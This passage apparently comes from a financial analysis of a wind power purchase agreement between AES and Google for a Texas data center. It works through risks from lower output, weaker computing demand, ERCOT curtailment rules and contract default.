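#### Output and power prices

If the wind farm's capacity factor were 35 percent instead of 40, the farm would produce about 414,000 MWh less each year. At $45 per MWh, AES and its partner would lose nearly $19 million in annual sales. Google would have to buy that energy elsewhere and would have less clean power to count. GIP's complaint about the performance of AES's renewable plants suggests this risk deserves attention, although GIP was also trying to lower the purchase price.

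If market prices fell to $30, Google would pay about $69 million a year more for the output of both plants than a competitor would pay for the same energy on the market. That difference is large for a wind farm but very small compared with the $40 billion Google is investing in Texas through 2027. After the contracts end, AES bears the price risk on plants that will then be 20 years old.

#### Weaker demand for computing

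Google could stop after the first two buildings if it needed less computing than expected. If those buildings used half of the planned 850 MW, the plants would produce about 0.9 million MWh a year more than the campus used. Google would lose about $27 million a year if it sold that surplus at $15 per MWh, a plausible price in windy hours. Idle buildings and servers would probably cost it much more.

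AES would keep its PPA income but lose the chance to supply later phases. The county would collect less property tax than it had hoped. Other Texas customers could pay for transmission lines built for a larger campus, unless the PUCT adopts the proposed 20-year minimum bill and applies it to this campus.

#### New curtailment rules

The Texas Legislature meets again in January 2027 and could extend the 30-minute shutdown rule to data centers beside new plants. Google would bear the cost of interrupted computing. Its PPA could offset some of that cost when the wind is blowing, but on a calm evening Google would have almost no power to sell. If ERCOT ordered the campus off while the wind farm was producing 200 MWh in an hour, Google could sell that power. At the Texas price cap of $5,000 per MWh, it would receive $1 million for electricity that cost it $9,000.

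ERCOT can also order the plants to cut their output when power lines are full. The seller often bears the loss under a PPA if the grid operator orders the cut, and the buyer bears it if the buyer requested the cut. Some PPAs split the loss or set a yearly limit. Neither company has published which terms apply at Wilbarger.

#### Default

Google is unlikely to run out of money, but the contract may be with one of its subsidiaries, so a guarantee from the parent would matter. If Google defaulted, AES could still sell the plants' power to someone else.

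A default by AES's project companies would hurt Google most when power prices were high. A plant selling at $45 per megawatt-hour in a $70 market earns far less than it could, and a US bankruptcy court can let a failing company abandon such a contract. Google could then claim damages, but it might collect little beyond the letter of credit or guarantee.

AES tries to finance its plants with "non-recourse" loans, whose lenders can claim the plant but not AES's other assets. This helps protect each plant from trouble elsewhere in the company. It also means that AES could hand a failing plant to its lenders and owe nothing more, unless it had given Google its own guarantee. The lenders would probably want to keep the Google contract if it paid more than the market price.
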